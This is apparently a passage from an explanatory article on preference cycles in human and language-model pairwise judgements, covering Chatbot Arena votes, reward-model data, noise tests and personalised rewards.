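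Cycles seem to be less common in political elections. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that Condorcet's paradox is possible but probably not widespread. They also report simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives but only 59% with 50. A language model can give far more than 50 responses to a prompt, so cycles may not be as rare among its responses as they are in elections.

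The largest data set comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.8 million votes on 129 models and found that allowing for cycles barely improved predictions of votes not used in the fitting. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model in an Arena data set, although the votes did not fit a total ordering.

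One score per model still fits the Arena votes imperfectly. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues found that, in votes between versions of the same model, the log-odds of the better one winning were 1.37 times what the scores predicted. The scores put the models in the right order but underestimate how often the better one wins. A poor fit to a single score makes a cycle likely but does not prove that there is one, as *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) points out.

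Arena votes are also averaged over many prompts, which could hide cycles among the answers to a particular prompt. Data used to train reward models provide more direct evidence. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that about three quarters of its pairs were objective, and that cycles and conflicting labels clustered in the rest, which were more subjective. It keeps a Bradley–Terry model and corrects or gives less weight to judgements that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model.

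Language models' choices can form cycles too. Chawla and colleagues asked seven models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks, using four wordings and both orders of presentation. In one task, on runaway-car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

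*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found fewer cycles in more capable models. Across 20 models answering Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the probability of a cycle was −0.67. Without the six models that strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position, the correlation weakened to −0.60 and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant.

### Noise, disagreement or one person's values?

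A cycle in the data need not reflect anyone's values. If three responses are equally good and a fair coin decides each comparison, two of the eight possible patterns of wins are cycles. A quarter of such triples would therefore look cyclic, so a count of cycles means little unless it is compared with the count that noise alone would produce. Human judgements are noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical annotator in two widely used data sets routinely treated similar prompts inconsistently. If noise caused the cycle, the sensible remedy is to collect more judgements rather than train a model to randomise among responses.

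Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise around one ordering could explain their models' choices. If a model chooses $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$ at least half the time, then with independent noise it should choose $x$ over $z$ at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models violated this condition more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of presentation stayed the same. But a violation need not be a cycle. A model that chooses $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$ 70% of the time each, but $x$ over $z$ only 60% of the time, violates the condition even though its majority choices still rank $x$ first. The test also assumes independent noise, and Bakshi and colleagues show how similar options could break that assumption.

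A mixture of several transitive orderings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ordering did. In the car dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.57 for human judgements. Combining several transitive orderings can therefore produce a cycle, whether the orderings come from different people or from different tendencies in one model.

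When a cycle comes from disagreement between people, collecting more judgements does not remove it. But each of the three managers still has a best site, and only their combined preference is cyclic. The company can build only one depot, so it has to combine their rankings, for example with a maximal lottery. A language model, by contrast, can give different people different answers. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that fit separate rewards to groups or individuals, so that each person gets a response that ranks high on their own transitive ordering. They also note that personalised answers may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.
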